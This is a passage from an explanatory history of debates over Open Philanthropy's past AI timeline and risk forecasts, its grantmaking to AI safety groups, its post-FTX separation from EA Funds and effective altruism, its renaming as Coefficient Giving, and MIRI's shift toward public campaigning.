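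Under Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, somebody asked whether a median under 30 years held today would qualify. Yudkowsky first answered that it would show the holder was smarter than a potted plant. He then explained that only opinions from before ChatGPT counted, because ChatGPT had changed which opinions would earn a person contemptuous looks. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had settled on whatever views got the best mix of looks from the people it cared about. Two days after his post went up, another user asked *Why does Eliezer make abrasive public comments*.

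The cut-off is reasonable, since we can learn little about anyone's judgement in 2020 from a belief that became respectable in 2023. It also makes the charge easier to check, because much of what Open Philanthropy's people thought before the cut-off is on record.

### What the people in charge believed

Yudkowsky was roughly right about Open Philanthropy's general views. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, who said he had some knowledge of the funder beyond what it published, agreed that if one had to assign it a view around 2020, it would be a median forecast of about 30 years and a 10 per cent chance of ruin. Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the Oxford effective altruists, thought Yudkowsky exaggerated but had the direction right.

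Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI work from 2016 to 2022, expected transformative AI later than Cotra did. In November 2021 he gave it at least a 10 per cent chance by 2036, 50 per cent by 2060 and two in three by 2100, and he later said this had also been his view for several years before that. His forecast fits Yudkowsky's recollection that leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI later than she did. By December 2025 Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 50 per cent chance by about 2031.

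On the risk, Karnofsky's view was further from the picture Yudkowsky had drawn. In August 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover "under 10% or over 90%". He repeated the remark in December, after ChatGPT's release, which led to an argument in the thread about its date. Karnofsky indicated that he had held a view like this for most of the period, and said he would now lower the top of the range to perhaps 50%. Yudkowsky objected that "takeover" might include pleasant outcomes. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, who did not usually defend Open Philanthropy, thought Karnofsky had clearly meant something catastrophic and that stating the lower limit was helpful.

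So the man in charge of a great deal of AI funding thought the chance of disaster was at least 10 per cent. That barely meets the half of Yudkowsky's test about risk, and it doesn't help meet the half about dates. Forecasts from the Future Fund, the foundation that Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX fortune funded, give a similar result. In September 2022 its staff published a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe from losing control of AI, assuming human-level AI by 2070, but only a 20 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2043.

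### What the money was for

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, disputed the link drawn between the funder's beliefs and its grants. Commenting on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he argued that most of its AI safety money went to work aimed at cases where AI came within 30 years and the risk was above 10 per cent. He said many staff thought those cases likely, and many thought grants could do the most good in them.

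A funder can act this way without expecting AI soon. Suppose it gives AI a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, and thinks a grant would do ten times as much good in that case because few other people would have time to help. A grant aimed at the early case is worth 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units of good, and one aimed at the later case is worth 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the funder should prepare for the early case even though it probably won't happen.

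Open Philanthropy's own statements are better evidence for this than Shlegeris's impression of its staff. In 2016 Karnofsky said, in a statement Shlegeris quoted, that a more than 10 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2036 was important to ranking the cause as highly as Open Philanthropy planned to. He also said that he spent a lot of time between 2016 and 2022 asking what to do if transformative AI was ten years away, or five, or three. Open Philanthropy had justified its $30 million grant to OpenAI partly by what would happen if transformative AI came within 20 years. It would have had much less reason to make that grant if it had simply assumed a date of 2050.

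Whether this meets Yudkowsky's test depends on how his question is read, since he asked about "dissenting views" and not about people. If he was asking whether the possibility of early AI had power over the money, it did, over tens of millions of dollars. If he was asking whether people who actually expected early AI had that power, Shlegeris's answer suggests that they did, but it is incomplete, because he said that many staff had median forecasts under 30 years without naming any grantmaker who did.

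Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that a funder that tells researchers the danger is probably distant and survivable, but that it would like some papers just in case, will get papers that do more harm than good. He blamed both who gets funded and what grantees learn to say. Shlegeris asked in reply whether his own previous claims were beside the point. They do seem to have been, since Yudkowsky had asked where the money went and was now objecting to its effect on the people who received it.

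There is some evidence both for and against that effect. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI once asked somebody at Open Philanthropy for their opinion on a question, and was frustrated when they declined to give it because they did not want grantees to adapt to the funder's beliefs. Yudkowsky remembers hearing nearly the opposite, though staff may have treated grantees differently. The same researcher thought that people deferred a good deal to Open Philanthropy anyway, mostly because of its reputation for careful thought, and that rationalists deferred to Yudkowsky in the same way.

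He also doubted that a different forecast would have changed many technical grants. Cotra (2021) had suggested otherwise in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the movement's forum. She said that the difference between 2032 and 2050 "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization" and that staff were working on projects that could convince them of much earlier dates. The first statement supports Yudkowsky's case, because it means that the forecast affected funding decisions. The second is hard to reconcile with the claim that Open Philanthropy had picked its date to please its friends.

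Karnofsky's own defence was that good decisions don't require good predictions. A trader, for example, can decide whether to buy a share and how to limit the loss without working out the full range of possible prices. He also thought Open Philanthropy would often have done worse by following the people with the shortest timelines. As he remembers it, they mostly wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and some wanted him to maximise the amount Open Philanthropy gave away.

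### Oxford in 2017

The evidence Toby Ord gave in reply to Yudkowsky went against his claim about Oxford. In 2017, Ord had run an exercise with well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, though not with Nick Bostrom. Each participant drew a curve for the chance of human-level AI by each year, without seeing the others' curves. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Their median was 2034, then 17 years away, and six of the eight dates were less than 30 years away. Ord's own median was 2034, and in his 2020 book *The Precipice* he put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 10 per cent.

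William MacAskill remembered 2017 as the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare", when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that human-level AI might be five years away. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, thought it was 10 to 20 years away. MacAskill said he had been wrong about timelines himself and that nobody should treat him as a stand-in for Oxford. Yudkowsky had named MacAskill on LessWrong as the main example of the people he meant.

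The group was small, at eight people, and an institute that studied threats to human survival would attract people who worried about AI. But Yudkowsky was making claims about these people, and he was wrong about most of them. Their dates don't meet his test, because the Future of Humanity Institute was applying for grants, not awarding them. If anything, Ord's list makes the question about Open Philanthropy more awkward, because many people in its own circle expected AI in the 2030s, yet three years later its main published forecast was 2050.

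### Whether Open Philanthropy promoted the later dates

Tom Davidson's report on how fast AI would advance accounted for AI systems speeding up the work of improving AI, which Cotra's model had left out. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander gives the report's main prediction as about three years between AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Open Philanthropy published the report in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and a suspicious reader might think it had held the report back until the subject was safe to discuss.

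The person who did much of the engineering for the model disputed this in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. They said Davidson had the basic argument working in a spreadsheet by December 2021, spent a year adding features and collecting comments, and had a nearly final version well before ChatGPT. Another commenter pointed out that a large, timid organisation could hardly have noticed the change in mood, revised its strategy and polished a long report in two months. This disposes of the suspicion but doesn't meet the test, because having a spreadsheet that few people have seen doesn't promote a view or fund anyone.

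One commenter pointed to a 2017 paper that Oxford researchers had written with Finland's foreign ministry. It quoted a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. The paper did present diplomats with a date less than 30 years away, but that date came from the surveyed experts, and Open Philanthropy did not publish the paper.

A stronger example is an essay Cotra herself published in July 2022, which argued that, without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI would probably lead to AI takeover. Open Philanthropy later put it on its list of key writings by staff, next to her forecast and Carlsmith's work. An essay makes only modest use of an organisation's reputation, and Yudkowsky had said that forum posts by mid-level staff did not count. But to the extent that the 2020 forecast counts as promotion, this essay should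 too. Cotton-Barratt saw all these reports as honest attempts by staff to work things out in public. Yudkowsky agreed that they were earnest, but replied that there were "higher things to aspire to in life besides earnest error".

The most damaging testimony on publicity came from someone who attended a private talk in 2018. According to the attendee, the hosts were about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI, and they wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that discussing short timelines openly would persuade others that AI was important to get into, but not that it was dangerous. They had thought this through, and MIRI's staff have had the same worry. But as a result, some of the people closest to the funder kept forecasts of earlier dates private while later dates went into reports. Yudkowsky's charge holds up fairly well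 on this point, though nobody seems to have intended the result.

### The essay contest and the superforecasters

Yudkowsky also brought up an Open Philanthropy contest that offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. By his account, all the money predictably went to people who argued for later AI timelines and lower risk. He compared such arguments to telling Stalin that the country needs two Stalins, a criticism that asks for more of the same.

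He was right about the results. Open Philanthropy split $225,000 among six essays, all of which argued that AI was further off or less dangerous than people worried about it thought. It warned readers not to assume the winning essays reflected its settled research preferences.

The results are weak evidence for his theory, though. The Future Fund started the contest, and Open Philanthropy took over the idea after FTX collapsed. One commenter had the impression that Open Philanthropy's staff were not excited by the entries. More importantly, the prizes were awarded in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, so his own rule excludes them. If ChatGPT had made short timelines respectable, a funder that followed fashion should have been rewarding them by then.

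Yudkowsky suspected something similar of the superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. He said a funder could hire such a group and be told that AI had a 1 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI then did. A commenter checked the tournament he seemed to have in mind, held in 2022, and found that the superforecasters had put the chance at 5 per cent or more. They were still far too sceptical about AI in general. For example, they expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, although Cotra had already predicted $1 billion for 2025.

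That comparison counts against Yudkowsky, because forecasters who wanted to please Open Philanthropy would have moved towards its numbers, but the tournament's forecasts were much further from the truth than Open Philanthropy's. Open Philanthropy also had not funded the tournament specifically, although in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million for the organisers' later research. Jacob Steinhardt, who had run separate AI forecasts with Open Philanthropy's money, reported that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, including some very good forecasters who specialised in AI. Yudkowsky conceded that he should take more seriously the possibility that the superforecasters had forecast honestly and done terribly.

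### Yudkowsky's own predictions

Several people asked whether Yudkowsky had done any better. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would have killed everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he tweeted that parents conceiving a child that day "may have a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten, which would be in 2028. Both were partly jokes. A commenter argued that Yudkowsky should not get credit for joking when Cotra had written a long report, and treated 2028 to 2030 as Yudkowsky's median forecast. The commenter adjusted Cotra's forecast from 2050 to about 2056 to make it refer to an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy without people, and calculated that Yudkowsky would be closer than Cotra if such an AI came before 2037. He put the chance of that at 55 per cent.

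Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" can be better than saying many wrong things. The commenter replied that Yudkowsky had not been neutral, since he attacked people who forecast 2050 as fools but said little against those who forecast 2027. Yudkowsky then said he had disliked the title *AI 2027* but had not objected because he expected objecting to have no effect. Kokotajlo said that he and his colleagues would probably have changed the title, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he may have made a mistake.

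Karnofsky made the fairest version of the complaint, saying he knew of very few people who, before ChatGPT, had given dates as specific as his that now look more accurate. He credited Kokotajlo with doing so and said Yudkowsky's statements tended to be vague and hard to interpret. A critic may reject a forecast without supplying another, but a funder can't easily act on the rejection alone, because it still has to decide how much to spend this year and how much to save.

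### The forecasts and MIRI's money

Neither report can explain the five grants that MIRI received, because Open Philanthropy had recommended all of them before Cotra or Carlsmith published. Staff may have held the same views earlier, and Cotra had been working on her report since May 2019, but the grants were growing fastest during that period. The reports could have mattered only to a later renewal, and MIRI was so well off in 2021 that it had little need to ask for one.

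The earlier reviews of MIRI's research also contradict Yudkowsky's account. Open Philanthropy's advisers and Daniel Dewey had thought MIRI's mathematics was least likely to help if advanced AI came soon, so they saw the prospect of early AI as a reason to give MIRI less money. If they had been more confident that it was at least 30 years away, they would have seen MIRI's slow theoretical work as a better investment.

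## After FTX: the funder and the movement draw apart, 2022 to 2025

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and it soon emerged that Sam Bankman-Fried had committed fraud on a huge scale. His Future Fund closed. For most of a year, people working on AI safety and other catastrophic risks had been able to apply to two very large funders with ties to effective altruism, and now only Good Ventures was left.

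Dustin Moskovitz did not enjoy being the movement's only large donor. He wrote on its forum in June 2024 that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening", and that after FTX collapsed he became fixated on the lack of other donors. He had never thought two large donors were enough, but he had expected more to follow.

Other people had relaxed as well. One commenter in the same discussion had advised against earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) and now largely regretted that advice. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone complained that Open Philanthropy had refused to pay for his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, two grant programmes that might have brought in new donors. He said its staff had also discouraged him from doing the work. Someone replied that Jaan Tallinn, whose money those programmes gave away, was the natural person to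 pay for them, and Habryka granted that the refusal was not crazy. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear it and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time.

The collapse also hurt people linked with effective altruism, even those who had nothing to do with FTX. Moskovitz found that outsiders saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's worldview". In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, his late 2024 appeal for donations, Habryka blamed the collapse for a fall in traffic and activity across almost everything close to the movement. He thought LessWrong had lost fewer readers than 80,000 Hours or the movement's forum.

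Lightcone had bought a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into a conference centre. FTX demanded the return of $5 million that it said had helped pay for the purchase, according to a news report that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Habryka recalled that Lightcone had already spent or committed the money when FTX failed, and that it was in the red until about the third quarter of 2023. He asked Open Philanthropy for money to settle with the creditors, and it declined.

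### The separation of EA Funds

EA Funds runs the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the movement's own projects, as well as funds for animals and global health. In August 2023 its head, calebp (2023), in *EA Funds organisational update*, announced that it and Open Philanthropy would move apart. Open Philanthropy had been paying all of EA Funds' running costs and a substantial part of the budgets of the Long-Term Future and Infrastructure Funds, although most of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from other donors. The two bodies also shared people:

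| Person | Role at EA Funds | Role at Open Philanthropy | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Daniel | Chair of the Infrastructure Fund since mid-2021 | Staff member since November 2022 | Left the chair on 2 August 2023 |
| Asya Bergal | Chair of the Long-Term Future Fund since February 2021 | Staff member since April 2021 | Planned to leave the chair in October 2023 |
| Claire Zabel | Regular adviser to the head of EA Funds, as a board member of its parent charity | Senior programme officer who supervised both chairs | Another board member took over the meetings |

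Open Philanthropy's staff proposed the first steps. With the Future Fund gone, both sides wanted small projects to have somewhere else to apply, and they hoped people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. They also wanted to limit the harm each could do to the other's reputation. The most telling reason was that several of EA Funds' own grantmakers believed they should give Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight when choosing grants than either calebp or the Open Philanthropy officer who assessed EA Funds thought necessary.

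Open Philanthropy offered to give each fund $2 for every $1 it raised from other donors over the next six months, up to $3.5 million per fund, instead of making another fixed grant. The offer excluded very large donors, such as anyone who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the field, because Zabel did not want the funds to depend on the same few people.

The Long-Term Future Fund thought it could spend $1 million a month on good projects and expected donations of about $120,000 a month. The two-for-one match would raise that to $360,000, leaving a gap of $640,000 that another $213,000 a month in donations would close once matched. According to an update to the *EA Funds organisational update*, the fund had used up its match by 21 December, so donors must have given an average of about $380,000 a month, more than three times the forecast.

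Zabel asked people not to read the match as a strong endorsement, because it was meant to give more weight to the opinions of outside donors. In 2016, by contrast, Open Philanthropy had chosen the size of its first grant to MIRI largely for the signal it would send. One commenter suspected that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in MIRI and that the match was a farewell payment. Both explanations could be true, and Zabel did say that Open Philanthropy wanted to save its support for the projects it thought best.

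The separation gave EA Funds new chairs and new donors but did not make it fully independent of Open Philanthropy. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended another $602,000 for its running costs, mostly salaries (Open Philanthropy, *EA Funds Operating Expenses*, 2025). When EA Funds later announced that it would merge with the Centre for Effective Altruism, *EA Funds and CEA are merging* told donors to expect that support to continue.

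### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some sub-causes. It said it had added new subjects faster than its leaders could get to know them, and now wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. It took responsibility for the decision, saying Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it, and stressed that it was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work. The cuts came to less than a tenth of any one programme.

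Good Ventures did not publish a list of the cuts, so readers of the movement's forum compiled one. It included wild animals, invertebrates such as insects and farmed shrimp, and the possible interests of AI systems. One person thought gene editing had been cut too. The total budget for farm animals stayed the same. Habryka reported that the cuts also affected the rationalist community, including Lightcone.

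Under 5 per cent of the budget could still be a large sum. Good Ventures funded $575 million of grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023, and 5 per cent of that is about $29 million. Lightcone's whole budget for the following year was $3 million, about half of one per cent of the 2023 total. A funder of this size can stop paying most of an organisation's costs with little change to its own spending.

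In the discussion that followed, Moskovitz argued that money was no longer the scarcest thing he had to give, and that every area he funded also took "energy, attention, stress, political influence". He was willing to give these to causes he felt strongly about, such as AI safety, but less willing when he was unsure. He had thought for a long time about whether to fund insect welfare instead of more work for chickens, cows and pigs, and had not been persuaded. He preferred that someone who believed in it take the lead.

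He also felt responsible for what his money did. He said he didn't want to wake up and find he had paid for a platform for "somebody I personally loathe". He had disagreed too often with the results of earlier grants to trust the community by default, and he added, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." This was a large change, because Open Philanthropy had been set up to find grants that its donors did not have time to judge themselves.

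Somebody suggested that Moskovitz give a large endowment to an independent grantmaker, which could then fund unpopular ideas without involving him. He had once proposed this himself, but his team had talked him out of it. He gave an example from San Francisco, where many people disliked him because they thought he had supported Chesa Boudin, the controversial district attorney. He had not voted for Boudin, but in 2019 he had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. A public statement explaining this had helped only a little.

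Habryka told Alexander Berger that if he surveyed Open Philanthropy's staff, they would say the decision meant they could no longer make a non-trivial part of their most valuable grants. Berger replied that he certainly agreed with "non-trivial", though not necessarily with Habryka's description of the change as huge.

### The Lightcone case

Open Philanthropy's retreat from Lightcone began before Good Ventures' announcement. Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists two grants from September 2022 worth $4.5 million over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) describes a smaller sum, $2.96 million over two years. Most of this was for the LessWrong forum and exploratory work on new projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Good Ventures' change of mind in 2024 explains why LessWrong then lost its support too,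 but it can't explain why Open Philanthropy had already dropped the other projects.

By November 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and needed $3 million for the next year. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community's ecosystem and funding* reproduces Habryka's account of its finances. Habryka wrote that, as far as he knew, most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong very much worth funding, but Good Ventures would not accept the recommendation. Lightcone had lost two of its three biggest funders and still had the third, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Pollock guessed that Moskovitz's worries about his reputation were fallout from FTX.

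Habryka also had a wider complaint. Good Ventures had said it was leaving certain subjects, which suggested that an organisation could still get money for its work on others. Habryka said the rule was closer to a blacklist, because an organisation associated with certain ideas or people could get nothing. Lightcone is a good example, because it runs LessWrong, one of the main places where people publish and discuss AI safety research, and Good Ventures was still expanding its support for AI safety. When Habryka put the point to him, Moskovitz answered that broad strokes had been necessary in practice. Habryka thanked him for clarifying and agreed that the original announcement had not been a lie.

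Lightcone kept operating with money from other donors. A year later, in *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (habryka, 2025), Habryka asked for about $2 million more.

### Was it about reputation?

Habryka made the charge most fully in April 2025, in the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). He said that in mid-2023 or early 2024 Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation, which tightly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. Grants had to look safe at first glance as well as carry little risk of embarrassment, he said, because the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

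Moskovitz had already answered much of this in 2024, but his answer didn't settle it. Habryka had written that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna seemed to care about things that hurt their public reputation, or that were "weird" in a way that might impose more costs on them. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, but that the costs also fell on the movement. He later withdrew the reply, saying that everyone had misunderstood it. He had meant to agree that there were costs besides reputation, but people kept quoting him as though reputation were the only one. After trying several times to correct this, he said it had been a mistake to speak up.

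A reader defended Moskovitz along these lines in the discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, and Habryka answered that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but confirmed the general account. Habryka's answer seems about right. Moskovitz never denied that reputation mattered, and he wrote that he had cut funding where his conviction was low and the potential for pain was high. But he would have chosen differently if he had cared only about press coverage. As one commenter pointed out, nearly all the bad press of the previous year had been about things Good Ventures continued to fund, especially work on extinction from AI. Moskovitz replied that he belonged to the "less is less" school of public relations.

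Habryka and Moskovitz mainly disagreed about how strange ideas affect a movement. Habryka argued that open discussion of odd questions, such as whether insects suffer or people could upload their minds, had attracted some of the most capable people in AI safety, as well as other donors, among them Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. If he was right, the cuts would reduce the total money available. Moskovitz, reasoning from his own experience as a donor, suggested that Habryka treat the episode as evidence of how attractive these ideas were to people he might care about. He said Habryka had instead concluded that those people were wrong.

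Moskovitz complained in particular about rationalists, who value "decoupling", which means judging an idea separately from who holds it and what else it is associated with. He thought this habit let people with fringe opinions take part, even in events run by others. He said he could not control which norms the community chose, but he could control whether he paid for them.

Habryka is not a neutral witness, because he had lost a lot of money through these decisions and had told Moskovitz that he thought the combined grantmaking of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was bad for the world. One reader of the podcast transcript found it self-indulgent and thought it gave the funders enough reason not to support Lightcone. But much of what Habryka said about how the decision worked agrees with what Moskovitz and Berger wrote.

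His account may leave out another cause, the change of leadership at Open Philanthropy. Someone in the podcast discussion had read through about four years of its grants and judged that nearly all those that might help with superintelligent AI were made before Holden Karnofsky left. Habryka himself thought that Open Philanthropy would probably be good for the world if Karnofsky still ran it. If the change of leadership mattered that much, Moskovitz's reputation can explain only part of what happened.

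### Was it about party politics?

Later in 2024 Habryka also said that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy would not fund anything "even slightly right of center" in policy work, because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party and didn't want conservative associations. He feared that other organisations would avoid working with the right because they might lose all their funding, and that AI policy would become partisan.

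Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, replied around the turn of 2025. He first said that his team regularly recommended conservative work to "several funders" and that such work was especially urgent. A reader asked whether it meant anything that he had not listed Good Ventures among those funders. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI. He called the limits fuzzy and very far from what Habryka had described, and he would not say in detail which kinds they covered.

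Muehlhauser argued that this should make little difference to anyone's plans. Other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for conservative work on AI risk, and his team had spent years looking for projects good enough to fund. Good Ventures also paid for plenty of work that engaged with Republicans. Habryka doubted that Open Philanthropy was in touch with most of the people who could do such work.

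They were partly talking about different things. Good Ventures was happy to fund work that engages with Republicans without being conservative itself, such as a programme that places experts in the offices of both parties. Habryka was mainly concerned with groups that belong to the right. Another critic, who was less troubled than Habryka by political caution, suggested asking what share of a supposedly bipartisan organisation's staff are Republicans. This critic also thought that Open Philanthropy avoided controversy yet still had a poor reputation among many journalists and policy people.

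In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures had reopened some of these subjects. Besides the interests of AI systems, Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and some research on the long-run future, case by case. Open Philanthropy said the change was not huge in practice, given its work with other donors. The change does show there had been a political limit, but not that it was as strict as Habryka believed. The announcement did not mention Lightcone or the rationalists.

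### What a refusal means

Muehlhauser had written his statement because he kept meeting mistaken ideas about his team, particularly among rationalists and effective altruists. He said that outsiders could not infer the reason for a refusal, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Open Philanthropy often turned down work it considered good and important because another funder was a better fit, or because staff had other priorities that quarter. Nor did a grant mean Open Philanthropy agreed with everything the grantee did. It had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed such a risk.

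His team also advised more than 20 other donors. Over the previous year it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to catastrophic-risk work, some of it at organisations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. These donors made their own decisions and declined most of the team's recommendations.

Habryka thought this made the change sound smaller than it was. In his view, a refusal used to reflect the staff's opinion of a grant, because until 2023 Good Ventures approved almost everything, and staff had told him it would be extraordinary for Open Philanthropy to reject a grant that most of them thought better than average. Muehlhauser said that had never been true, since staff often disagreed and did not decide by majority vote. They also disagreed about Habryka's belief that Good Ventures still supplied about 95 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced. Coefficient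 Giving (2025) later put other donors' contribution in 2024 at over $100 million. If Good Ventures gave roughly $600 million, as Habryka estimated, other donors supplied about 14 per cent of the total, or 8 per cent if Open Philanthropy is credited with only half of their money, as Habryka assumed for one large project.

Muehlhauser's advice is sound for anyone trying to guess why a particular grant fell through, but it is less useful to someone planning a career. That person needs to know which subjects the largest funder will not fund, whatever the reason, and in 2024 the only list came from commenters on a forum.

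He also disputed the impression that his colleagues were cautious because they weren't worried about AI. In 2025 he wrote that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to think that superintelligence built in circumstances much like today's would probably kill everyone or leave people "severely disempowered". He was more agnostic when he took other people's opinions into account. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how confident anyone can be about technology that nobody yet understands, not about what one can say in polite company. He encouraged people who were more certain to make their case loudly, but credited most of the practical progress so far to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes.

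### What each side expected of the other

In early 2025 Ozzie Gooen, who runs a small research institute in the movement, listed his impressions of why people on both sides kept disappointing each other. Because Open Philanthropy paid for the large majority of the movement's activity, many effective altruists assumed that the organization and its leaders were thoroughly EA and at least partly accountable to the community. He thought Open Philanthropy avoided taking responsibility for the movement and did not claim to be especially EA. Its leaders, in his view, would mostly deny that they had to explain their decisions to the community.

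Gooen traced this to two ideas of what effective altruism is for. Many members see a community whose people share goals and look out for one another. In his view, Open Philanthropy saw a source of talent, and sometimes of ideas and money. It might give a local group $20,000 if it expected more than $20,000 of value from the members who went on to useful jobs. He thought each idea led to different concerns:

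| If effective altruism is a movement, its funder cares about | If it is a recruiting network, its funder cares about |
|---|---|
| Its health and growth over many years | People it could hire soon, and new money |
| The welfare of all its members, not only the most productive | People who might become a liability |
| A name for honesty | Members who are not too annoying with their criticism |

Gooen used the FTX affair to show what could go wrong. He had assumed that somebody senior had checked the Future Fund. He learned later that Open Philanthropy had deliberately kept its distance, partly because it regarded the Future Fund as a competitor. The Centre for Effective Altruism was in no position to check the fund either, because FTX funded it and Bankman-Fried had once sat on its board, so nobody was responsible for checking. He thought Open Philanthropy had great power over the movement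 without the duties of a chief executive with the same power.

Moskovitz replied that holding the community accountable to its funder was just as hard. He said he could withhold money afterwards, though he would lose a lot of goodwill by doing so, but he could not stop Bankman-Fried from giving interviews. He also could not stop the one or two effective altruists who seemed to have joined DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and were helping to dismantle the American aid agency USAID. Gooen answered that most effective altruists would never have held Open Philanthropy responsible for those people.

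Some people who worked between the funder and the movement described their own experience. A staff member at the Centre for Effective Altruism thought Gooen's description sounded about right and preferred to think of Open Philanthropy as a funder, not a collaborator. But nobody at Open Philanthropy had ever asked this person to run the movement's forum to maximise career changes. A former organiser of the German community, who had been paid from a grant, had felt unable to justify activities such as mentoring newcomers or renting a room for group events, because the results were hard to measure. The organiser had guessed what a funder would want, much as the managers at EA Funds had, and no funder had forbidden these activities.

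Gooen's account is probably too simple, as he admitted. The same organiser pointed out that people usually need to encounter a community many times before they change careers, so even a funder that wanted only recruits would have a reason to keep the community healthy. The organiser's experience suggests how that reason can be overlooked when a grantee has to show results.

### Becoming Coefficient Giving

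Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Berger told Vox that the change was not meant to solve a problem. He presented it as a return to the original plan, which was to advise many donors once Open Philanthropy could handle Moskovitz and Tuna's money. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that she had always hoped for this. Outside donors gave more than $200 million on its advice in 2025, at least double the minimum it had reported for 2024. To attract more donors, it turned its programmes into funds that anyone with enough money could join.

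Coefficient Giving also gave practical reasons for its new name in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Gertler, 2025). People kept mistaking it for better-known organisations. Journalists had arrived at meetings thinking it was part of OpenAI, and some would-be grantees had thought it belonged to George Soros's Open Society Foundations. The word "open" also suggested more transparency than the organisation still offered. In 2014 the word referred partly to its unusual transparency, and staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with an expert. They stopped as the organisation grew because it took too much work. On the new website, each fund's own selection of grants replaces a single central database.

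The word "coefficient" in the new name refers to a number that multiplies whatever stands next to it. "Co" also stands for working with others, and "efficient" for getting the most out of each dollar. Neither Berger's essay on the change nor the official explanation of the name mentions effective altruism.

Gertler addressed the relationship with EA separately, in a note for the movement's forum. He answered "Nope" to the question of whether it would change. Coefficient Giving would go on funding bodies such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it still regarded the movement as "a community of people who share many of our goals". That is how a friendly outsider would describe it. In 2013 GiveWell had called itself proud to be part of the movement, and in 2016 Karnofsky had said that he personally identified as part of the community. Judging by these descriptions, the organisation had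 moved some way out of the movement.

Outsiders have been slower to separate the funder from the movement. In *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025), Vox called Open Philanthropy "inescapably associated" with effective altruism. Smith wrote in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the connection had put the funder years ahead of others on AI safety and had also made it a target for people in the AI industry who think fears about the technology are overstated.

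## MIRI's turn to public campaigning, 2020 to 2026

MIRI was giving up the research that Open Philanthropy had paid for while Open Philanthropy was moving away from effective altruism. In 2020 MIRI was mainly a research institute, but by 2026 its main aim was to persuade governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

### Why the research stopped

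In 2017 MIRI's leaders became more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. According to MIRI's own history, they added a second line of research that relied more on engineering than their mathematical work did. They kept new research private by default because they feared it could help someone build superintelligence sooner. In December 2020, ten months after Open Philanthropy's last and largest grant, Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Because so much of the research was private, outsiders can't easily judge whether they gave up too early.

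For the next two years MIRI looked for a better plan. It kept both lines of research going on a smaller scale, and its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. Staff wrote up their general views, which were bleak. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and didn't think hard work alone could fix it. MIRI thought the rest of the field was doing little better, because most researchers avoided the hardest parts of the problem or assumed them away.

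### From research to a demand for a halt

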